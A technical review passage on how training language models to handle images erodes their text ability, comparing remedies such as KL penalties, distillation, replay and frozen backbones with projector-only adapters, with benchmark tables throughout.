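After the image run, perplexity was 17 times the original model's in one chain and 142 times in the other. When Colasurdo and colleagues asked the first chain's model to continue an English sentence, it produced only blank space, though it could still draw in the style it had just learned. Its MMLU score fell only from 47.7 to 47.2 percent, so a multiple-choice test alone could have failed to show that it had stopped writing English.

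The final text run restored ordinary English in both chains, even though the weights had by then moved further from their original values. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, because a small change in a direction that the text output depends on can do more damage than a larger one elsewhere. But not all the abilities learned in the first stage returned. At the end of the chain that began with Welsh, perplexity on Welsh was 40.8, about what it would have been without the Welsh training.

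Li and colleagues had much better results with a sequence of LoRA runs on LLaVA-1.5, an earlier vision-language model. They trained it on five subjects in turn, starting with satellite images and other remote sensing. After the fifth, it still scored 77.2 percent on remote sensing, compared with 32.3 percent before any training. They used a new adapter for each subject and merged it into the weights before starting the next, whereas Colasurdo and colleagues kept training one adapter. That might explain some of the difference in results. The tasks might also explain some of it, because Li and colleagues trained their model only to produce text, while the collapse in Janus-Pro came from training it to produce pictures.

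For this reason, the collapse implies less about ordinary vision-language models, which output only text. Training them on images constantly trains their text output too, even if the answers are narrow. The danger is more direct for a model that also generates images or sound.

### Holding the model to its original answers

In Janus-Pro's image run, the loss depended only on the picture output, so nothing in the training penalised changes to the text output. Colasurdo and colleagues repeated the run in the Welsh chain with an added penalty, computed on passages from Wikipedia:

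KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

The sum is over every possible next token w, where p(w) is its probability under the model in training and q(w) is its probability under the original. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives each 0.5, the penalty is about 0.51. The penalty is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

With this penalty, English perplexity after the image run was 13.5 instead of 229.8, and the model learned the anime style as well as it had without the penalty. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth had been much less effective. Welsh perplexity still rose from 9.6 to 669, and the model learned less of the style.

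Only the penalty changed between the two runs, so the comparison isolates its effect, but it covers one chain and one kind of text, since the passages for the penalty and the test came from different parts of the same Wikipedia collection. The penalty also preserves only what the original model could do. Perplexity on Welsh ended at 169, far lower than the 4,634 without the penalty but still higher than before the model had any Welsh training.

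Distillation trains one model to match another's output probabilities. Here the original model is the teacher and the finetuned model is the student. This is simple for plain text because both models can process the same input, but the original language model can't interpret images, so its predictions about an image question would be of little use.

In *LinguDistill*, Irawan and colleagues let the teacher use the student's representation of the image. The student processes the image and the question first, computing keys and values for every position in each layer. The frozen teacher then processes the same prompt, but each of its layers applies its own queries to the student's keys and values. This requires no extra modules because the two models have the same architecture. The teacher uses its original weights for everything else, and its predictions serve as a fixed target, so no gradient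 passes through it.

The loss for the student is an average over the N tokens of the answers:

L = (1/N) Σ [α(d) · T² · KL(q_T ‖ p_T) + (1 − α(d)) · (−log p(y))]

Here p is the student's distribution, q is the teacher's, and y is the correct token. The first part rewards agreement with the teacher, and the second rewards the correct answer. The temperature T flattens both distributions before the comparison, so less likely words count for more. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The factor T² keeps the gradient from shrinking as T rises.

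The weight α depends on the dataset d. It is positive for eight datasets that mainly require reasoning or knowledge, and zero for nine that require reading documents, charts or other text in pictures, which the teacher never learned to do. After training, the teacher is no longer needed, and the model is the same size as before.

Irawan and colleagues applied this to nanoVLM, which has 460 million parameters and was already a vision-language model. They trained several versions for 4,000 steps and averaged each version's accuracy across three text-only multiple-choice tests, two on science and one on sentence completion.

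| Version | Text-only average | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vision-language model | 44.4 | 76.0 |
| Plain finetuning | 38.2 | 72.6 |
| Plain finetuning, eight datasets only | 38.4 | 72.2 |
| Distillation on all datasets | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Distillation on the eight datasets | 44.4 | 60.0 |

The fall from 44.4 to 38.2 is 14 percent of the score but about a third of the margin over guessing, since the tests mostly have four options. In the last row, the model was trained on all 17 datasets, with the teacher's signal only on the eight, which restored the text average completely. Giving the teacher's signal less weight worked just as well on text, so its exact strength doesn't seem to matter much.

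The restored score is that of the starting vision-language model. Irawan and colleagues do not give the original language model's scores on these tests, so we don't know how much language ability, if any, it lost when it was first trained on images. Plain finetuning is also a weak baseline here, because at a learning rate of 0.0001 it lowered nearly every image score as well as the text scores. All the versions used that rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lower one would have prevented the loss without a teacher. It also doesn't test text replay, because every training example included an image.

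The distilled model recognised printed words almost as well as the plainly finetuned model, but its score for finding specific information in receipts and forms was 84 out of 200, compared with 147. It sometimes returned a neighbouring entry or rounded a number, and it turned the meaningless string "PEAEC" into "peace". The teacher's bias toward likely language helps with ordinary sentences but causes errors when the right answer is an exact copy of unlikely text.

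Zhu and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the teacher was the vision-language model as it was just before training on each new skill. Since this teacher could process images, it needed no borrowed keys and values. Distillation largely prevented forgetting when they trained all the feed-forward matrices, though it could reduce how much the model learned. Together with the Janus-Pro result, this suggests that distillation works across several settings. But none of these experiments tests a text-only language model's text ability after its first training on images.

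### Giving the backbone easier input

Yu and colleagues did start with text-only models. Their method, Deep Pre-Alignment (DPA), first passes images through a small vision-language model with 0.6 billion parameters. This is intended to reduce how much the backbone has to change to use the image features.

| Backbone | Text average before | After standard training | After training with DPA |
|---|---|---|---|
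| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.9 | 45.1 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76.3 | 53.1 | 58.1 |

DPA reduced the loss by about a third in the smaller model and a fifth in the larger one, while average performance on eight image tests rose by 1.9 and 3.0 points. Most of the benefit for text was in mathematics. In the larger model, the MATH-500 score was 13.8 points higher with DPA, while the other two text scores were only 1.1 and 0.1 points higher.

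The small model's skill with images made little difference. Even when its projector started from random values, the overall gain was about the same. The gain seems to come from the additional language-model layers. DPA still leaves a loss of 15 to 18 points, so it would need to be combined with another remedy.

### Training on images from early on

In joint training, there is no finished text-only model to damage. In matched comparisons in *More Than Seeing* and the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, jointly trained models did about as well on text as text-only ones. Both models in the Qwen3-Omni comparison trained on the same text, and the multimodal one also trained on images, audio and video.

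Because both models are trained on the same text, a difference in scores cannot come from one being trained on better mathematics problems, which is the main uncertainty about NVLM. But the multimodal model then processes more data in total. Under a fixed computing budget, images would have to replace some of the text, and the text-only model might score higher. The average gain in the Qwen3-Omni comparison was also only about 0.7 points, from one pair of models. That is too small to show that images improve language ability, but it suggests they did no noticeable harm.

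These comparisons cover only pretraining. Later training on narrow instruction data can still damage a jointly trained model's language ability. Distillation from a stronger text model, which is part of Qwen3-VL's recipe, can hide this damage.

Joint training doesn't help someone who already has a language model and wants to add images to it. Dai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no clear evidence that models trained from scratch on mixed data did better on image tasks than models built on an already trained language model.

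### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table lists the remedies by strength of evidence, strongest first. "Matched comparison" means researchers compared training runs that differed, as far as possible, only in the remedy.

| Remedy | Effect on text-only ability | Matched comparison | Started from a finished language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | about equal to a text-only model | yes | no |
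| Text replay | from large losses to gains of 4.3 points | no | yes |
| DPA | loss reduced by a fifth to a third | yes | yes |
| Distillation from the original model | back to the starting level, or close to it | yes | no |
| LoRA | losses from 1 to 23 points in single runs | in some studies | yes |
| Lower learning rate | protected in *Wings*, at a cost on images | yes | yes |
| Training selected matrices | not measured | on image tests only | no |

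Joint training comes first because its comparisons isolate the effect of the added data, cover many text tests and include models of several sizes. Text replay is next because it has produced the best results in large models built from fully trained language models, but nobody has separated how much of those results comes from preserved ability and how much from new learning. The evidence for DPA is better controlled, but the effect is only partial.

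Distillation may deserve a higher place once someone tests it in a larger model on mathematics and programming. So far, the direct evidence on text comes from a 460-million-parameter model and a single chain of training runs in a 7-billion-parameter model. LoRA and lower learning rates reduce forgetting in some settings, but neither is reliable enough to replace testing the finished model. Selective training has strong results on image tasks and could protect text ability equally well. Running a few text-only tests on Zhu and colleagues' models would show whether it does.

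## How much visual ability does freezing give up?

A frozen backbone needs none of these remedies, but it may limit what a system can do with images. Researchers have tested this by training the same system with and without freezing, and their results seem to conflict. Training the language model lowered scores on image tasks in Flamingo but raised them in NVLM.

### Flamingo did better frozen

Alayrac and colleagues made this comparison, like their other design tests, in short runs of their smallest model. VATEX tests video captioning, COCO tests photograph captioning, and MSVD-QA tests question answering about videos.

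| Backbone | COCO | OK-VQA | VQAv2 | MSVD-QA | VATEX | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.5 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 53.4 | 70.7 |
| Pretrained, then trained with the rest | 81.2 | 33.7 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 53.9 | 62.7 |
| The same, with the original text data mixed in | 83.0 | 42.5 | 53.3 | 35.1 | 51.1 | 68.6 |
| Trained from random values | 74.8 | 31.5 | 45.6 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 57.8 |

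Training the pretrained backbone lowered the overall score by eight points. The score on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, fell by a fifth, but video captions did not get worse.

The team also tested a frozen backbone pretrained on C4, a smaller and less carefully filtered text collection. It scored 34.4 on OK-VQA, 47.1 on VQAv2, 53.9 on VATEX and 62.8 overall, almost the same as the finetuned backbone. Since the finetuned language model and this weaker one did badly on the same tasks, finetuning probably destroyed knowledge and language skills that the tasks required. The ability to use images may have been unaffected.

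Mixing in the original text data restored the OK-VQA score, which supports this explanation, but the overall score stayed two points below the frozen model's. The backbone's learning rate in that run was also a tenth of the new layers' rate, which may account for part of the OK-VQA recovery.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model must change to use images well. It does show that damaging a backbone's language ability also lowers its scores on image tasks.

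### NVLM did worse frozen

Dai and colleagues trained two versions of NVLM-X, their cross-attention model, at each of two sizes. In the first stage of training, they froze the backbone in both versions and trained only the new layers. In the second stage, instruction tuning, they unfroze the backbone in one version.

| Test | 34B frozen | 34B trained | 72B frozen | 72B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
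| VQAv2 (photographs) | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 63.4 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| MMMU, validation set | 51.6 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 57.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 51.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | 72.4 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 84.2 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 72.4 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 80.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 74.4 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
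| DocVQA (documents) | 73.2 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| OCRBench (1,000 points) | 696 | 802 | 722 | 828 |

Freezing made almost no difference on ordinary photographs. It lowered scores by three points on MMMU at the larger size, and by four to eight points on diagrams, charts and text. The frozen 72-billion-parameter model's scores on AI2D, TextVQA and ChartQA are identical to one another, which could be a copying error, but freezing also lowered scores on DocVQA and OCRBench.

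A larger backbone did not generally close the gap. Freezing lowered the OCRBench score by 106 points at both sizes, and on DocVQA the frozen 72-billion-parameter model scored lower than the trained 34-billion one. The gap shrank much only in mathematics, from 7.4 points to 4.0.

Dai and colleagues think the backbone has to adapt quickly to tasks and instructions absent from its text training. The instruction data included the training questions for VQAv2, AI2D, TextVQA, ChartQA and DocVQA, so these scores partly measure how well each version learned a task it was trained on. Of the five, only VQAv2 was also in the first stage's data, which gave the new layers much longer to learn it. It is also the only one on which freezing did not lower the score at the larger model size. Longer training on documents and charts might have narrowed the other gaps too. But shorter training can't be the whole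 explanation, because the first stage included other collections of documents, charts and text in images.

### Cross-attention or image vectors in the input?

Flamingo and NVLM-X have large new layers inside the backbone. In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) tested how much visual ability a system without such layers loses when its backbone is frozen. They joined the same vision encoder to Mistral-7B in two ways, through cross-attention layers and through vectors added to the input. They trained each model for 6,000 steps and averaged its scores on VQAv2, TextVQA, OK-VQA and COCO, again with four worked examples per prompt.

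| Design | Backbones frozen | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors, 729 per image | 51.8 | not tested |
| Input vectors, condensed to 64 by a resampler | 60.3 | 69.5 |
| Cross-attention | 66.7 | 67.3 |

With all pretrained weights frozen, cross-attention scored 6.4 points higher than the input-side design, which used 64 input vectors. LoRA put the input-side design ahead by adding 9.2 points to its score and only 0.6 to cross-attention's. Laurençon and colleagues give the larger gain as 12.9 points, which does not match the scores in their table. Based on these results, they chose the input-side design for Idefics2, the 8-billion-parameter model they later released.

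The number of new parameters may explain the result with frozen backbones. According to Laurençon and colleagues' later tutorial, the cross-attention model had 2.5 billion new parameters and the input-side model had 0.74 billion. This difference can't explain the reversal, because LoRA added only about 0.2 billion and the cross-attention model still had far more in total. The position of the trainable parameters probably matters more than their number.

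In the input-side design, the connector produces a vector hⱼ for part of an image without using the question, so the same vector has to serve whether a user asks for a car's colour or its number plate. The backbone's attention matrices determine what each word draws from that vector. If these matrices are frozen, training can change only hⱼ. LoRA can change the matrices too, so the backbone can learn to extract the image information relevant to the question. A cross-attention layer already has its own trainable matrices, so it has less to gain from LoRA.

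The team used LoRA because full finetuning of the input-side model kept diverging, even with a much lower learning rate. They did not test the models on text alone, so it is unknown how much language ability was lost with LoRA.

Other evidence suggests that freezing the backbone hurts visual ability when the only new part is a projector. Dai and colleagues did not try this when instruction-tuning NVLM-D, their input-side model. They expected poor results because VILA's developers had gotten them in a similar experiment, and they attribute such results to the projector's limited capacity.

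### Adding trainable copies of frozen layers

If new parameters inside the backbone are what a frozen system needs, they don't have to be cross-attention layers. In the Inner-Adaptor Architecture, a team at 360 AI Research placed trainable copies of some of Llama 3 8B's own layers directly after the originals. For a frozen layer F and its trainable copy I, the model computes

x_out = I(F(x_in))

Image vectors enter through a projector, as in LLaVA, and the copies process them together with the words. The model also has trainable copies of the embedding table and the output layer. Prompts without an image skip all the copies and use only the original model, which preserves its text-only behaviour.

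The team first tried a version closer to Flamingo's, with a gate G that starts at zero:

x_out = F(x_in) + G(I(x_in))

The version with a gate worked less well. *IAA* suggests that one round of training may be too little for the gate to reach a good value. The final design has no gate, so it changes image prompts from the first training step.

The closest comparison is with LLaVA-Llama3. It was trained on 1.2 million examples from the same source and has the same backbone, but that backbone was finetuned.

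| Test | LLaVA-Llama3, trained backbone | Eight inserted layers, frozen backbone |
|---|---|---|
| MME (perception) | 1,506.0 | 1,560.2 |
| MMBench, English | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 61.6 | 64.2 |
| MMMU, validation set | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| MMLU (text only) | 55.8 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval (text only) | 38.4 | 59.2 |

The frozen system did slightly better than LLaVA-Llama3 on every image test and far better on text. But it also had more parameters, because the adapters add eight layers to Llama 3 8B's 32. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of freezing, since LLaVA-Llama3 might also have improved with extra layers.

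Increasing the data to 1.5 million examples raised the English MMBench score from 69.9 to 72.7 and the MMMU score from 37.1 to 39.8. Going from eight to 14 inserted layers then added 2.2 points on MMBench but only 0.1 on MMMU.

The team also trained the model to locate objects from descriptions such as "the man on the left". The eight-layer version scored 89.2 on the validation set of RefCOCO, a benchmark for this task, after training on 2 million examples. MiniGPT-v2 scored 88.7 after training on about 21 million. A frozen language model can evidently learn to give precise positions. But none of these tests involves reading dense documents, the task on which freezing hurt NVLM-X most.

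### Why the experiments disagree

| System | Backbone parameters | Where the new parts are | Score | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (2021) | 7 billion | before the input | VQAv2, four examples | 38.2 | 29.2 |
| Flamingo-3B | 1.4 billion | cross-attention at every layer | five tests, four examples | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Idefics2 experiments | 7 billion | cross-attention | four tests, four examples | 66.7 | 67.3 (LoRA) |
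| Idefics2 experiments | 7 billion | before the input | four tests, four examples | 60.3 | 69.5 (LoRA) |
| Inner-Adaptor Architecture | 8 billion | copied layers | MMBench, English | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| NVLM-X | 72 billion | ten cross-attention layers | DocVQA | 76.4 | 82.9 |

The quality of the training data probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Frozen trained on short captions, and Flamingo on captions and web pages. Finetuning a language model on either kind of data offered little benefit and risked a lot of damage. NVLM-X instead finetuned its backbone on varied instructions about images, mixed with text good enough to improve its mathematics.

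The training schedules also differed. Dai and colleagues unfroze NVLM-X's backbone after its new layers were already working, then trained it at a peak learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of Flamingo's standard rate. Flamingo's finetuned backbone was trained alongside new layers that started from random values. That backbone was also about fifty times smaller than the larger NVLM backbone, and in PaLM-E the smallest model lost the most language ability.

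Freezing does better on few-shot tests because the backbone acquired in-context learning from text, and training on captions can weaken it. The NVLM tests instead measure how well a system has learned particular tasks. Flamingo's five tests also include none on charts or documents. The two experiments conflict much less on photographs, where freezing helped Flamingo and did not hurt the larger NVLM-X.

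All of these backbones are small or old by the standards of 2026, and a much stronger language model might need less adjustment.

### A 50-million-parameter projector on a 743-billion-parameter model

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published results for several frozen language models, including GLM-5.2. They took the vision encoder, which has about 400 million parameters, from Kimi K2.6, a model that can already process images. They also froze the encoder and trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters.

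The projector did not start from random values. Kimi K2.6 already had one, but its outputs suited Kimi's input space and not GLM's. The models' vocabularies share 95,369 tokens, so Lee and colleagues used the shared words to fit a translation between the two spaces. For each token t, let e_t be its vector in Kimi and e′_t its vector in the new backbone. They chose the matrix W and the offset c that minimise

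Σ_t ‖W e_t + c − e′_t‖²

This is ordinary least squares and takes minutes on one GPU. They then applied the translation to image vectors. The last step of Kimi's projector is W₂u + b₂, where u is the output of its earlier layers, so translating its result gives

W(W₂u + b₂) + c = (W W₂)u + (W b₂ + c)

This has the same form as before, so the new projector has no extra layer. It starts with weight W W₂ and bias W b₂ + c instead of the old values.

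For the Qwen3 models, the error remaining after translation was 77 to 89 percent of the total squared length of the target vectors, so the two spaces are far from being rotated or stretched copies of each other. Most of the alignment had to come from training.

In the first stage, the projector learned from 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. Kimi K3, a newer model, had written the questions and answers. The second stage used reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, with each problem converted to a picture so that the model had to read it through the projector. For each problem, the model produced eight responses, and each earned a reward of

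R = 0.25 · (correct format) + 0.25 · (some reasoning) + 0.5 · (correct answer)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. Responses without both some reasoning and a final answer earned nothing. Training compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two responses are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six have wrong answers in the right format and get 0.5. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the correct responses have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then updates the projector's weights to make the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

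### What the image added

Lee and colleagues trained a similar adapter for Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, and ran a blind control for every test.

| Test | Chance | GLM-5.2 blind | GLM-5.2 with images | Nemotron blind | Nemotron with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
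| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

BLIP-2, an earlier frozen system, scored 34.0 on MMMU. GLM-5.2 scored nearly 30 points higher without any images, and adding images raised its score by only another 7.8 points. Most of the improvement on this benchmark since 2023 therefore comes from better language models and does not depend on a working projector.

On MMMU-Pro, images added 14.5 points, well beyond the margin of error of two to three points. They helped most when the picture contained information that the question did not repeat. On MMMU's accounting questions, accuracy rose from 36.7 to 56.7 percent. On its art questions, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 56.7 percent, but that drop is only two questions because the validation set has 30 per subject.

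The gains on basic perception were uneven. Images added 24.4 points on questions about the spatial relation between objects and 20.2 on relative depth, but only 4.1 on locating objects. On relative reflectance, which asks which of two surfaces has the lighter colour regardless of the lighting, images lowered the score by 14.1 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to GLM-5.2's reasoning leading it away from the right answer. Qwen3-32B, with the same encoder and its own projector, scored 41.0 on this task, compared with 28.4 for GLM-5.2, so the encoder alone cannot explain the low score.

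### Larger backbones

Lee and colleagues also trained projectors for four sizes of Qwen3, with the same data and settings throughout.

| Backbone | MMMU-Pro after first stage | MMMU-Pro after both stages | MMMU | BLINK, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 26.5 | 31.9 | 49.1 | 44.4 |
| 8 billion | 35.6 | 41.3 | 63.0 | 47.0 |
| 14 billion | 44.5 | 45.3 | 62.6 | 49.8 |
| 32 billion | 44.4 | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.6 |

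MMMU-Pro scores rose steeply up to 14 billion parameters and then levelled off. Blind scores stayed roughly flat across the four sizes, so the rise does not come merely from better guessing. A larger backbone seems to make better use of the same images.

The plateau at 32 billion is less certain. In all four 2,048-step runs, the training loss stayed nearly level for hundreds of steps and then dropped sharply. The drop came at around step 700 for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models but at around step 1,100 for the largest. The largest model therefore had fewer steps to improve after the drop, and its final loss was higher than the 14-billion model's. Longer training might have raised its score.

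GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored about 12 points higher than the best Qwen3 models. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues allowed Qwen3 only 6,144 tokens per answer but allowed the two larger models 131,072.

Since GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMMU-Pro, Lee and colleagues suggest that the task, not the language model, sets the limit. Their result for GLM-5.3 makes this doubtful. With the same training recipe, GLM-5.3 scored 62.9 with images and 41.9 without, a gain of 21.0 points. They used slightly different test settings, but its score without images was almost the same as GLM-5.2's, so the settings probably explain little of the increase.

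GLM-5.3's score depends on the content of the images. Converting them to grey or adding moderate noise made no clear difference, but very heavy noise cut accuracy to 41.3 percent, about the same as with no image.

Basic perception depended less on the size of the backbone. GLM-5.2 scored 50.9 on the single-image BLINK tasks, slightly below Qwen3-32B, which has under a twentieth as many parameters. A larger language model can use more knowledge to answer a college-level question, but it can't recover visual details that the encoder missed.

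### Questions about several images

GLM-5.2 scored only 1.8 points higher on BLINK's multi-image tasks with the images than without them, which is within the margin of error. With images, it gave no answer that the scoring program could recognise in 44.5 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent without them. The program picked an option at random whenever it could not recognise an answer.

Those random picks pull the score towards chance, so the model might have done well on the questions it did answer. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. If the unanswered questions were as easy to guess as the rest, accuracy on the answered ones was

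(39.6 − 0.445 × 37.1) / 0.555 ≈ 41.6

which is still close to the blind score. The same calculation for Nemotron, with 30 percent unanswered, gives about 51. Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to compare images does not emerge at any size from training on single images, but Nemotron had the same kind of training and gained 8.8 points. Its gain suggests at least some ability to compare them.

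A further experiment shows that GLM-5.2's weakness is at least partly due to training data. Lee and colleagues continued training the projectors of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 examples of one visual task at a time. For the BLINK tests, they combined each question's images into one picture and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. Comparing probabilities avoids unrecognisable answers, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

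| Task | GLM-5.2 before | GLM-5.2 after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points between two views | 26.2 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 53.5 |
| Choosing the more similar picture | 57.8 | 84.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 |
| Matching art styles | 53.8 | 76.9 | 47.0 | 70.9 |
| Matching corresponding parts of different objects | 23.7 | 40.3 | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 23.8 | 33.8 | 19.2 | 16.9 |
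| Completing a jigsaw | 50.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 57.3 |

Training on just a thousand examples raised GLM-5.2's accuracy by more than 20 points on three tasks, with no change to the encoder or the language model. Its scores on nearly all the other BLINK tasks also rose, by up to 7.4 points. The projector clearly had the capacity for these skills but had not learned them from the original conversations.

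Matching parts between different objects improved much more with GLM-5.2 than with Qwen3-32B. These tasks require some understanding of what the parts are, for example to match a bird's wing to another bird's wing in a different pose. The backbone may therefore limit performance on these tasks. However, each result comes from a single training run, and GLM-5.2 did not improve on a separate test of matching parts by function.

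### Limits of capacity and limits of data

A projector with too little capacity might lose information about the image, or it might keep the information but fail to put it in a form that the frozen layers can use. GLM-5.2's projector merges the features of four neighbouring patches, a total of 4,608 numbers, into one vector of 6,144. Because the output is larger than the input, the projector need not discard anything, so the second problem is more likely.

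Frozen layers let each image patch attend only to earlier positions. This restriction suits text but is arbitrary for a picture, though it does not seem to be a problem. When Lee and colleagues let the patches attend to one another in both directions with Qwen3-14B, during training and testing, the MMMU-Pro score changed by less than half a point.

The Idefics2 experiments and VILA's results remain the best evidence that freezing limits a projector. LoRA's gain of 9.2 points is large, and frozen attention matrices are a plausible explanation. But a frozen system may also need more training. In four variants of Lee and colleagues' run with the 14-billion-parameter model, the sharp drop in loss came between steps 647 and 1,230. A researcher who stopped any of these runs at step 600 might have concluded that the projector was too small.

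Reading text is the hardest case to classify, because choices other than freezing have larger effects. Flamingo's resampler can lose the exact positions of letters. When Dai and colleagues trained a small Flamingo model on 30,000 documents, it could not memorise them until they removed the resampler. Image resolution also matters. In a separate, shorter run, NVLM-X 34B scored 62.3 on DocVQA with one low-resolution view of each page and 80.9 when close-up sections were added. That gain is three times the gain from training the same model's backbone.

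Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter vision model is the strongest reason to doubt that freezing the backbone prevents a model from reading text well. With its backbone frozen, it has a published DocVQA score of 92.2, compared with 82.9 for the finetuned NVLM-X 72B and 92.6 for NVLM-D. Meta trained the vision encoder, which Dai and colleagues left frozen, and the released model has 20 cross-attention layers where NVLM-X has ten. The systems also differ in training data, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the gap. But it suggests that the 6.5 points NVLM-X loses on DocVQA when frozen reflect a weakness in its recipe rather than an unavoidable effect of freezing.

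Flamingo's later results also indicate that the frozen backbone was not the main obstacle to better scores on TextVQA and VQAv2. Alayrac and colleagues finetuned the largest model on individual tasks with higher-resolution images, training the vision encoder and the new layers while keeping the language model frozen. Its TextVQA score rose from 36.0 to 57.1 and its VQAv2 score from 67.6 to 82.0.

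A small projector can also deliver printed text to a frozen backbone. In the reinforcement stage, Qwen3-32B's average reward reached about 0.8. A wrong answer earns at most 0.5, so at least 60 percent of the answers to the mathematics problems shown as images must have been correct. Clean printed problems are much easier to read than scanned forms or small chart labels, and Lee and colleagues used only multiple-choice benchmarks, without testing DocVQA or OCRBench.

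Lee and colleagues also did not train any of their language models together with the projector, so their results do not measure how much visual ability was lost by freezing. A finetuned GLM-5.2 with the same encoder and data would provide that comparison. Kimi K2.6 would be a useful second reference because it uses the same encoder, but they give no scores for it. It also has a different language model, so a blind control would be needed to tell how much of any difference came from vision.

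## What carries over when a frozen model is shown an image?

A frozen layer applies the same function to every vector it receives, but its weights were trained on text vectors, and a projector can produce very different ones. In GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues compared each image vector with every word in the embedding table using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity to the closest word averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same lengths. The frozen layers were therefore processing input that resembled no word in the model's vocabulary, and unchanged weights do not guarantee that they will process it as well as they process text.

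### How image training suppressed reasoning

GLM-5.2 and the Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning in a marked block before they answer. In the first stage of projector training, every sample answer began with an empty reasoning block. Training could change only the projector, so it favoured image vectors that made the frozen model close the block at once and answer. The vectors came to carry both information about the picture and something like an instruction not to reason.

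Lee and colleagues then tested the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained any reasoning:

| Backbone | MMMU-Pro | MMMU | BLINK, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| 8 billion | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| 14 billion | 81 | 79 | 58 |
| 32 billion | 62 | 72 | 80 |

When the prompt switched reasoning on, the two larger models usually reasoned, but the two smaller ones usually did not. Reasoning helped with college-level questions but not with basic perception. After the first stage, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 44.5 on MMMU-Pro with reasoning mode on, and a projector trained with the same recipe scored 33.2 with it off. On BLINK's single-image tasks, the scores were 49.4 with reasoning on and 49.7 with it off.

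The second stage, reinforcement learning, gave no reward to a response without reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model's average reward started at zero and the 32-billion model's at 0.72. If all eight responses to a problem earn zero, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The 4-billion model must therefore have produced some successful reasoning by chance, and training then made such reasoning more common. After 150 updates, the rewards of all four models were within 0.14 of one another. The 8-billion model's MMMU score rose from 51.8 to 63.0, while the 32-billion model's barely changed.

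Both stages changed only the projector, so the ability to reason must have been in the frozen weights throughout. No text benchmark could have detected the problem, because the projector does not run on text-only prompts.

### When an image makes the answer worse

Lee and colleagues blame GLM-5.2's reasoning for the 14.1 points it lost on BLINK's relative reflectance task when it was given the image, but their other results make this doubtful. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, with no written reasoning, GLM-5.2 scored 27.6, about the same as with reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 29.9 without written reasoning and 41.0 with it, which suggests that reasoning helped it.

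Images can also stop the model from giving a usable answer. On BLINK's multi-image tasks, 44.5 percent of GLM-5.2's responses had no recognisable answer. On the single-image tasks, 16.8 percent of Nemotron-3-Ultra's responses had none, compared with at most 3 percent without the image. Both models almost always gave a recognisable answer on MMMU-Pro. The projectors had trained only on single images, which may explain why missing answers were most common with several images, but not why Nemotron had difficulty with single images.

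### Adapter behaviour as a kind of prompt

Lee and colleagues warn that behaviours taught through the adapter "act like instructions in the prompt" and that a stronger prompt can override them. The projector and the user each supply part of the input, and the frozen layers determine how much each part affects the output.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the text and the image each add a number to a score s, and the model reasons with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). If the text contributes 2 and the image −4, then s = −2 and the model reasons 12 percent of the time. With the same image vectors, a more forceful instruction that contributes 6 makes s = 2 and raises the probability to 88 percent.

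The warning follows from the design but was not tested directly. The results with reasoning mode fit it only partly. The switch usually overcame the projector's influence in the two larger models but rarely in the smaller ones, so an adapter can override a text instruction. A projector can produce vectors that no typed text could, and these may affect the model more strongly than ordinary words.

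Prompts can override behaviour in finetuned models too. But a developer who finetunes the backbone can train it to resist particular instructions by changing the weights that determine which instruction the model follows when instructions conflict. Those weights stay fixed when only a projector is trained.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning carries over better, at least in Flamingo. Alayrac and colleagues trained it on web-page sequences with at most five images and 256 tokens, but the largest model could still use 32 examples:

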